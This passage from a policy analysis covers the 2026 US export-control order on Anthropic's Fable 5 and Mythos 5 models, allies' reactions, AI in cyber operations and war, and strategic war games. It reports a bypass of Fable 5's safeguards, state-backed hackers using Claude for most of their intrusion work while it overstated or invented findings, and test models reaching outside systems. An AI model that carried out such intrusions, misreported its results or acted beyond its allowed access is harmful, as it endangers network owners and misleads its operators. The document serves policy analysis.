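Anthropic's description of the order matches the last row, which also has the most doubtful legal basis. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* adds that the law assumes one party hands an identifiable item to another, whereas anyone can use a hosted model at any time.

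The government may have chosen export controls because it had no better legal option. According to Christakis, emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency whose source is substantially foreign, the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software as regulators can recall a drug. Export controls were available immediately, but they can't stop Americans from using an American product at home. That would explain why the order singled out foreigners.

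The courts have not settled the question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted it less than three weeks after issuing it. The later rule on rented chips avoids the same difficulty by requiring a licence to deliver the chips rather than to use them.

Members of Congress also objected to the procedure. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) called the order a "significant new application" of export control powers. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review export licence applications, so a company needed more agencies' agreement to export a controlled chip than the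 Commerce Department needed to cut off foreign users from a model.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and he compared the result to a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response. Kessler later told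 Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the government's response. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic described the technique as narrow and the software flaws it revealed as minor and already known. It later reported that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that if findings like these were reason enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

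Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 supports the government's concern. The company says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a general way to bypass them would have given the public those abilities. Officials had only hours to judge whether they were seeing the start of such a bypass.

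Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the particular finding. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. A dispute between the company and the government may also have influenced the decision. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic months earlier, the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But none of this shows that officials acted in bad faith on the afternoon of 12 June.

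### Allies without an exemption

It is hard to tell how much work the order interrupted. Woodward and Rogoyski relay a report that businesses that had built the models into their systems stopped in the middle of tasks. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost their tools, but it gives no source, and few hospitals could have come to depend on a model in three days.

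Cybersecurity was the most serious concern. More than 80 executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that the order took the best tools away from people who find and repair security flaws. The German broadcaster DW later counted more than 170 signatories. Christakis observes that, under the order, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital's security team could not.

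Britain asked for an exemption from the order, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a similar report about the other G7 members. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but Britain did not get its exemption. The Next Web also reported that insiders expected Trump to lift the order for the whole world before he would favour any one country, and that is what happened.

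France and the EU wanted to join a scheme that would give selected partners access. At the G7 summit in Evian, Emmanuel Macron talked with other leaders and the heads of AI companies about how "trusted partners" might use the best models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reports that European and American officials discussed such a scheme, but the US government promised nothing. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for "broad and inclusive" access.

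Other politicians wanted alternatives to American AI. Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes Carney blaming "overreliance on certain models" and urging countries to diversify, but he said nobody had done anything wrong. In France, Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. A European Commission spokesman said the order showed the need for technological sovereignty.

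The order affected British policy even after it ended. A parliamentary committee concluded on 7 July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, as eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports. The committee cited the limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of how much losing access to frontier AI would harm the economy and national security, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Officials expected to finish within weeks, but the government does not appear to have published the result.

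The June interruption probably cost little. If every British user had fallen back by four months for 18 days, the loss would have been about £200 million to £600 million, based on the growth rates behind the British government's forecast. The real figure was surely much lower, because hardly anyone had reorganised their work around a model released that week. This estimate leaves out the cost of any cyberattack that a better-equipped defender would have stopped.

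The Cabinet Office asked about losing frontier AI in general, a much larger loss than the June order caused. The order provides almost no evidence of how long ministries and firms would take to replace frontier AI.

### Whether customers left

CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* says that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that strict controls encourage buyers to switch even to inferior products, since these are better than nothing. Both claims are plausible, but there do not seem to be good public figures on how many customers left or came back.

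The best-known usage statistics can't show whether people who lost access to Fable 5 switched to Chinese models. Similarweb's shares of chatbot traffic are for May 2026, before the order. Microsoft's figures for the second quarter don't distinguish people who switched from those who waited. Companies like Vercel would have better evidence, because they can see how requests shift between developers' models from day to day.

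Most people who lost Fable 5 had no need to switch to a non-American model, because Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still available. A programmer who had changed a setting to try Fable 5 on Wednesday could change it back on Saturday. If few customers moved to Chinese or European models in June, we could not infer from that what they would do if Washington withdrew all American models at once.

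Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) mention that Rio de Janeiro, the Chinese developer Z.AI and the Japanese company Sakana launched rival models after the order. All three had almost certainly begun their work before 12 June, so the order may have affected when they launched the models and how they advertised them, but it can hardly be why they built them.

A slower change would show up in contracts and government purchases. In November, the Cabinet Office found that ten of eleven AI tools used American models, which suggests that the British government had not moved far from American models in five months. Without an earlier count, though, we can't tell whether dependence was rising or falling.

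### Denial and coercion

In June the United States met all of Farrell and Newman's conditions for cutting others off from a network, although its legal authority over Anthropic was open to question. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in his letter, and Anthropic complied within hours while disputing the government's case. A government can stop a service for a few weeks without being sure of winning in court, as long as the company is unwilling to risk prosecution while the court decides.

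Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as closing a chokepoint. Christakis rejects the popular European view that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe, since the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone and Americans lost them too. Christakis is probably right that Washington wasn't targeting Europe, but Woodward and Rogoyski are probably right that it can cut off foreign access. That ability matters more to a country deciding how far to rely on American models, because the next administration to use it may have a different motive.

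The episode is much weaker evidence that the United States can use AI to coerce other countries. Hirschman's influence effect requires the weaker country to have something to concede, and the United States made no demand of Britain, France or India in June. Even a government willing to give in would have had little reason to concede much to restore access, because the models were three days old, older ones remained available, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks.

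The order was also too broad to be a credible threat against a single country. If Washington can punish France only by cutting off American companies from the same model, French officials may reasonably doubt that it will. The exemptions of 26 June were more selective. With a list of approved organisations, the government can exclude one country's ministries without affecting anyone else, or require a political concession before adding them.

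A threat to cut off access also needs a promise that access will continue if the other side gives way. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile". A customer who expects to lose access at random has less reason to make concessions to keep it and more reason to have a substitute ready.

The clearest concessions came from an American company, Anthropic, which offered the government more testing, information and computing power while negotiating to get its models back. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for reviewing new models before release. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. If the reports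 are right, Washington may be able to deny access in future without issuing another order.

### Earlier cut-offs of digital services

In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing, then suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through a US government programme. About a week later, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed its support. This was much closer to coercion than the Anthropic order, because the United States wanted something from a foreign government and restored the service after getting it. But the satellite images were only part of what Ukraine stood to lose, so we can't tell how much they influenced its decision.

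Companies have also cut off foreign customers more broadly than governments seem to have intended. In October 2019 the software company Adobe said it would close every account in Venezuela to comply with American sanctions, but it kept its services running after the American government gave it a licence. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Microsoft was worried about European laws, which shows that governments outside the United States can also interrupt an American company's services in a third country.

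American AI developers have restricted Chinese customers on their own initiative as well. OpenAI began blocking requests from China to its API in July 2024, and Chinese competitors immediately offered discounts to the developers it had shut out. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company majority-owned by businesses from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever the company operates. Like COCOM's export controls, such lasting bans give Washington little leverage.

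Anthropic's ownership rule also shows that a developer can separate corporate customers by country. Checking who owns a business takes some work, but the developer can do it before signing a contract. Under the June order, Anthropic had to establish the nationality of each individual user at once. An order to stop serving one country's ministries and largest firms would be far easier to carry out, and Americans could keep using the model.

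## What advanced models have done in war and cyber operations

If Washington cut off a country's ministries and largest firms from the best models, the country's loss would depend on what those models can do that a good one can't. The clearest evidence comes from cyber operations, because developers and governments have published both real cases and controlled tests. There is less evidence from wars, and much of it comes from anonymous sources.

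### Spies using American models

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its model Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps and chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

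If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work on each target, the same team can attack five to ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's findings, which it often overstated and sometimes invented. Most of the campaign's tools were ordinary security software that anyone can download, so its advance was in volume. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already broken into some of its targets. A developer can easily withdraw a hosted model from a customer it knows, but not from one who lies about who they are.

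Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The data included mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and the complete development software for a drone's vision system. The operator spent several days working out how that system was designed and who supplied its parts.

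Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse Anthropic describes involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Less capable models were good enough for Russian intelligence and others. Criminals and a lone activist ran campaigns that Anthropic thinks would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that two Chinese undergraduates found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Because power is relative, a state gains little when almost everyone can acquire a skill that only states used to have.

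Anthropic caught these cases on its own service and considered them especially notable, so we can't tell from them how common such operations are. A careful intelligence agency would run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no foreign company could watch. Users who choose a Chinese company's model may still have their requests sent to an American one. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, exposed surveillance footage of a person this way.

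### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests can compare models on the same target. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that the best public models completed more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, while those available 18 months earlier had made almost no progress. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a full attempt cost about £65 and that no public model completed the whole attack.

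That simulation was The Last Ones, and models have since finished it and two others. The table's May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and its December results come from Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Simulated network | Best result | Result of another model |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
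| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | No earlier model had finished |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately built attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Even a very poor state could afford to attack hundreds of such networks at that price, so the main constraint is whether a state can get the model, and whether it can get it without safeguards.

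OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol less than five months before GPT-6.2 Astra, and the older model failed every time. Open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills by about as long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that an open-weight model published in November matches a closed one from June, though neither finished the hardest of AISI's new networks. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If so, a five-month lead lets the best model complete tasks about twice as long (2^(5/4.7) ≈ 2.1). On a target like Zero Energy, that could be enough for the leading model to succeed every time while the older one always fails.

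The test has limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in a row are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that this slightly older model could endanger real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52 per cent for avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. A spy who has to stay hidden for months may therefore have gained much less from GPT-6 Astra than a saboteur who needs only a few hours.

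Security tests in the summer of 2026 unintentionally produced some evidence from real networks. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached other organisations' systems during the tests, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so the incidents are better evidence of how poorly many real systems are defended than of what the most advanced models can do.

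### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Most attackers don't seem to need the best model. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI, which it blamed on freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. One of these tools was reportedly used to breach the European Commission, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use that tool.

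Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC launched its annual report, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the record number of flaws software companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements may describe different things. Attackers could have switched to AI without attacking much more often, or incident reports could have taken some weeks to arrive.

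The NCSC said the attackers had exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their tools were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A country without access to Mythos can therefore protect itself against most current attacks by updating its software and removing forgotten passwords. That advice will be less useful against a model that can solve Zero Energy, which AISI built to follow many of the recommended practices. After the December test, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of frontier models changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

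Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first. An attacker who breaks something in someone else's network doesn't have to repair it. A hospital can't let an AI agent disconnect machines whenever it detects a possible intrusion, so someone has to decide what the agent may do and answer for its mistakes. Horowitz argues that an army's adoption of an innovation depends on how much the organisation has to change, and the same seems true of cyber defence.

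### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the members.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each partner found an average of 200 in under two months, or about five every working day. Anthropic says the hard part is now confirming, reporting and repairing the flaws, which takes people and time. An organisation with the best model but too few engineers may find many weaknesses in its own systems that it cannot fix quickly.

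On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were included. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think allies may have been relieved, but only briefly. On 12 June the Commerce Department's order cut off foreign access to Mythos 5, the version Anthropic had by then given its partners.

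Countries outside Glasswing benefited too. When a partner repairs a flaw in a widely used browser or operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, including users in China. The tax ministry of an excluded country gets those repairs for free, but nobody will look for flaws in software that only the ministry uses. Losing access to the best model would therefore most harm the security of a country's custom-built systems.

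The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots using frontier AI within the British government helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. It does not compare them with what a good open-weight model would have found, and some of the gain may have come from searching for vulnerabilities at all, whatever the model.

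Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. RUSI, a London defence think tank, also argued that the ability to find software flaws would spread, noting that China's 360 Digital Security Group had reported significant progress with its own system for doing so. The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest Anthropic's forecast was about right. Glasswing's members had perhaps half a year to repair their software before anyone could download a similar model.

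### Early knowledge of weak cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This discovery could matter much more than any single software flaw. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

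Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to those standards. The United States also briefed Britain, whose cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

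A hypothetical example shows how much early knowledge helps defence. Suppose a ministry needs 18 months to replace the weak cryptography, and hostile states work out how to exploit it 12 months after the companies make the discovery. The ministry is exposed for six months if it starts at the time of the discovery, eight if it starts when Washington briefs its government two months later, and 18 if it starts only when hostile states can exploit the weakness. The host state therefore has a small advantage over an ally it briefs promptly, and both have a large advantage over a country that nobody warns.

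In this case the companies warned everyone, which made a briefing less valuable because most of the useful information was public. A country that got no briefing still knows which standards are safe and can start moving to them, though it can't tell which of its systems most urgently need to move.

The discovery could be more useful for spying. Intelligence agencies can record encrypted messages that they can't yet read and keep them until they can. New standards can't protect messages already recorded. If the United States has the methods as well as the warning, it might be able to read some of what it has already collected, including from allies, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. Any such advantage may be brief, because two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a developer some months behind them could do the same.

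Both discoveries came from models that no foreign customer could use, so even an ally with access to every public model would have depended on the companies or the US government to tell it about them. Allies can learn some things earlier by testing models themselves. AISI had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the British government knew what the model could do about as early as any government could.

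### American forces and their models

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Public accounts of how American forces have used the models since then vary in reliability. Two are on the record, and the others come from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed several uses of Claude by defence and intelligence agencies. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools had cut work on the Iran campaign from hours or days to seconds, and that people still decided what to strike.

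| Reported use | Who said so | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis, simulation, planning and cyber operations | Amodei, on the record | Claude |
| Sifting large amounts of data during the Iran campaign | Cooper, on the record | Not named |
| The January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro | Unnamed people, in the Wall Street Journal | Claude |
| Suggesting and ranking targets in Iran | Unnamed people, in the Washington Post | Claude |

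The accounts are consistent enough to conclude that American forces almost certainly used Claude to plan operations, but they provide much less evidence that the best model was necessary. Sorting reports and ranking targets quickly is valuable, but nobody has published a comparison with an older or open-weight model doing the same work. American commanders said they had struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. AI may have helped them find targets faster, but dropping the bombs took aircraft and munitions that Iran could not match, and we can't infer from the number of targets whether Iran then did what Washington wanted.

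The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the company's terms, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

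Although Anthropic is based in the United States, the US government did not get the two uses it wanted, and it then gave up others that Anthropic was willing to allow. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the dispute, according to a Nextgov headline that appears alongside Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Few organisations had more use than the NSA for a model that finds software flaws better than any other, because the agency breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government networks.

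Trump gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to replace Anthropic's products. This is one of the few public indications of how long a large military organisation expects replacing a frontier model to take, and it is the midpoint of the three to nine months in the earlier example of a cut-off. The Pentagon also had another supplier, since OpenAI agreed terms with it within hours of the break. If a middle power lost an American model, the same order might cover every other American developer, and the country may have no developer of its own.

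### Small models on Ukrainian drones

The AI that has most clearly changed the fighting in Ukraine is much smaller than the most advanced models. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so an ordinary attack drone often loses contact before it reaches its target. Developers have therefore added small vision models that run on a cheap computer aboard the drone and can steer it to a target the pilot has already chosen. In a 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar estimates that this guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

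If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, an army needs an average of 1/p drones per hit. On Bondar's figures, that average falls from between 5 and 10 to less than 1.5. The estimate is rough, but even half that improvement would greatly help an army short of drones and pilots.

A frontier model would be useless to a drone that has lost its radio link, because the model is far too large for the drone's computer and the drone can't reach one in a data centre. Developers need video of real combat for training, and it is scarce. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone footage since 2022. American laboratories can't make up for a lack of such footage by buying more chips, so Ukraine has something to offer allies that want to train their own drones.

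Washington would find it hard to take such models away from Ukraine, because Ukrainian forces hold the weights and the computers that run them. But Ukraine's advantage is hard to maintain. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone used a small Nvidia computer to find targets, and the theft of a drone's vision software suggests that Russian intelligence is looking for more such technology. If both armies improve their drones at the same rate, the war may become deadlier without changing either side's relative power.

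Frontier models could still affect the war through intelligence analysis, software development and espionage. Those uses are harder to observe than a drone strike, so their absence from public accounts isn't good evidence that they matter less.

### Whether AI decided the outcome

One successful case is enough to prove that a capability exists. Since December 2026, for instance, nobody can reasonably doubt that a model can break into a fairly well-defended network without human help, at least when no one is watching the network. Proving that AI decided a conflict also requires knowing what would have happened without it. American troops captured Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in January 1990 without such models, so the capture of Maduro 36 years later isn't enough by itself to show that Claude made the difference.

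Secrecy makes this harder, because governments have little reason to reveal their most useful operations, while companies report the attacks they stopped. The public record could therefore overstate or understate what the best models have done. The NSA may be able to make a better comparison than anyone outside it. If some of its teams lost Mythos 5 while others doing similar work kept it, the agency could compare what each accomplished over the following months, though it would probably classify the results.

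## War games, forecasts and surveys

Much of what AI has already done for states is secret, and nobody can observe what it will do for them in 2030. So researchers write fictional histories, ask forecasters when they expect developments to happen, poll the public, and have officials act out crises.

### Games about the arrival of AGI

The American research organisation RAND has run hundreds of short games about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. By October 2025, according to Girven, a RAND team had played nine scenarios a total of 52 times. The two-hour sessions took more than 1,400 player-hours in total, which implies about 13 players per session. The games are meant to prepare officials for decisions they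 may face, so how often something happens in them is a poor guide to how likely it is.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the question of national power. The players advise the American president. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, about three times what China's largest technology companies invested in 2025. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

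Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Neither group could easily tell whether the company's claim was true or whether China's timetable was realistic. Players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

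The six groups all played the same scenario, so the game can't show that belief in a lasting advantage made players aggressive. People who already favour confronting China may find that belief more convincing. A better test would be to tell half the groups, chosen at random, that the leader's advantage would last and the other half that China would catch up within six months.

*Intelligence Rising* is a longer-running game in which teams play governments and AI companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games that they and other facilitators ran between 2020 and 2024. In these games, races to build advanced AI tended to make the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Some games had several winners, and losing teams sometimes attacked.

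Teams that did no AI research barely affected the outcome, but this could easily be a product of the rules rather than a sign that middle powers will have little influence. If a game lets players gain power mainly by doing AI research, a team that does none will be weak however well it uses other people's models. The results also rely on facilitators' observations, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge could bias them.

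### Games with allied governments

In spring 2025 the Canadian think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office held a full-day exercise on AI and national security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes its findings as preliminary but urges governments to start preparing immediately for the most difficult scenarios.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the players' own government had backed, for cyberattacks. The ministers could not measure the danger independently and had to rely on the developer's account. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed a failure.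 In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost even the influence it had over FlowGPT.

These exercises are useful evidence about sovereign AI. A country that replaces an American AI developer with a domestic one no longer depends on the US government, but its ministers may still struggle to control the company or find out what its model can do.

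None of these European exercises tested what happens when an ally loses access to American AI, and no published game from 2026 seems to have done so. Such a game would not be hard to design. Officials could lose their hosted models during a wave of cyberattacks, then be told that the United States will restore access only if they meet a demand. If half the groups had already tested an open-weight replacement, the organisers could see whether preparation made officials more willing to refuse.

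### "Europe 2031"

*Europe 2031* is a fictional history by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues in which the EU ends up at the mercy of the United States and China. The Arq Foundation in Brussels published it one day before the American order of 12 June 2026, according to TechDefused's *Europe 2031 scenario goes viral and refocuses debate on EU AI sovereignty*. The story is an argument that Europe should make itself indispensable to others instead of trying to be self-sufficient, and its ending depends on a series of assumptions.

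| Year | What happens in the story | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A powerful open model sets off a wave of ransomware, and the United States and China ban open frontier models | Both governments give up open models, and the ban works |
| 2028 | Washington makes the Netherlands stop selling older ASML machines to China | Other EU members give the Dutch little support |
| 2029 | The United States rations AI by country, and most of Europe loses half the computing power it gets from American cloud companies | Chips remain scarce, and Washington overrides its own companies |
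| 2030 | Foreign firms outcompete European ones, and an American AI company buys struggling carmakers | AI transforms industry within years, and governments allow the purchases |
| 2031 | Washington demands control of ASML | Europe can't use ASML as leverage before losing it |

Some early parts of the story seem more plausible now than when it was published. An open-weight model has since roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in cyber tests, and attacks using AI have risen. But in the story, the organisations hit hardest are those that switched to weaker European models. This assumes that having the best model matters more for defence than it seems to have so far.

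The ban on open models is the most important assumption. If Europe could still download a model a few months behind the best, losing access to American models would do much less harm. Washington has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, but Beijing would give up one of its main ways of competing abroad if it restricted them too. A 2025 scenario from Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, also describes a two-way contest between the United States and China, but in it open models remain widely available.

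Rationing could hurt Europe even if it kept good models, because rationing limits how much AI a country can use. If AI did a fifth of the work in a country's economy and the country lost half its computing power with no replacement, it could lose up to a tenth of all its work, although it would presumably give up the least valuable uses first. A country with its own chips and open weights would lose less. At today's levels of use the damage would be far smaller, so this part of the scenario relies on AI transforming the economy by 2029, which won't happen if Ding is right that a general-purpose technology takes decades to spread.

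The ending also depends on Europe responding badly. In 2029 the EU considers using its "trade bazooka", a law that lets it restrict trade with a country that is coercing it, but too few governments vote in favour. In *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Schaefer (2026) recounts how the American vice president tells Dutch, French and German leaders in 2031 to hand over control of ASML or lose American computing power. Losing computing power would hurt Europe long before losing ASML's machines hurt the United States. That makes the threat believable, but it is also a good reason for Europe to bargain earlier, while ASML gives it leverage.

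If each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story would have a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵). Europe could also become dependent in many other ways, so this is not its overall chance of becoming dependent. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* objects that equally reasonable premises support different stories. For example, Europe might build huge data centres, sacrifice its own standards to do so, and still do little to limit American power.

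RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) explores different endings more systematically. It describes eight, including a "Cold War 2" in which many actors develop AGI, strengthening American rivals, especially China. Such stories help identify which assumptions matter, but they are less useful for estimating probabilities, because vivid detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as written.

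### How soon forecasters expect a transformation

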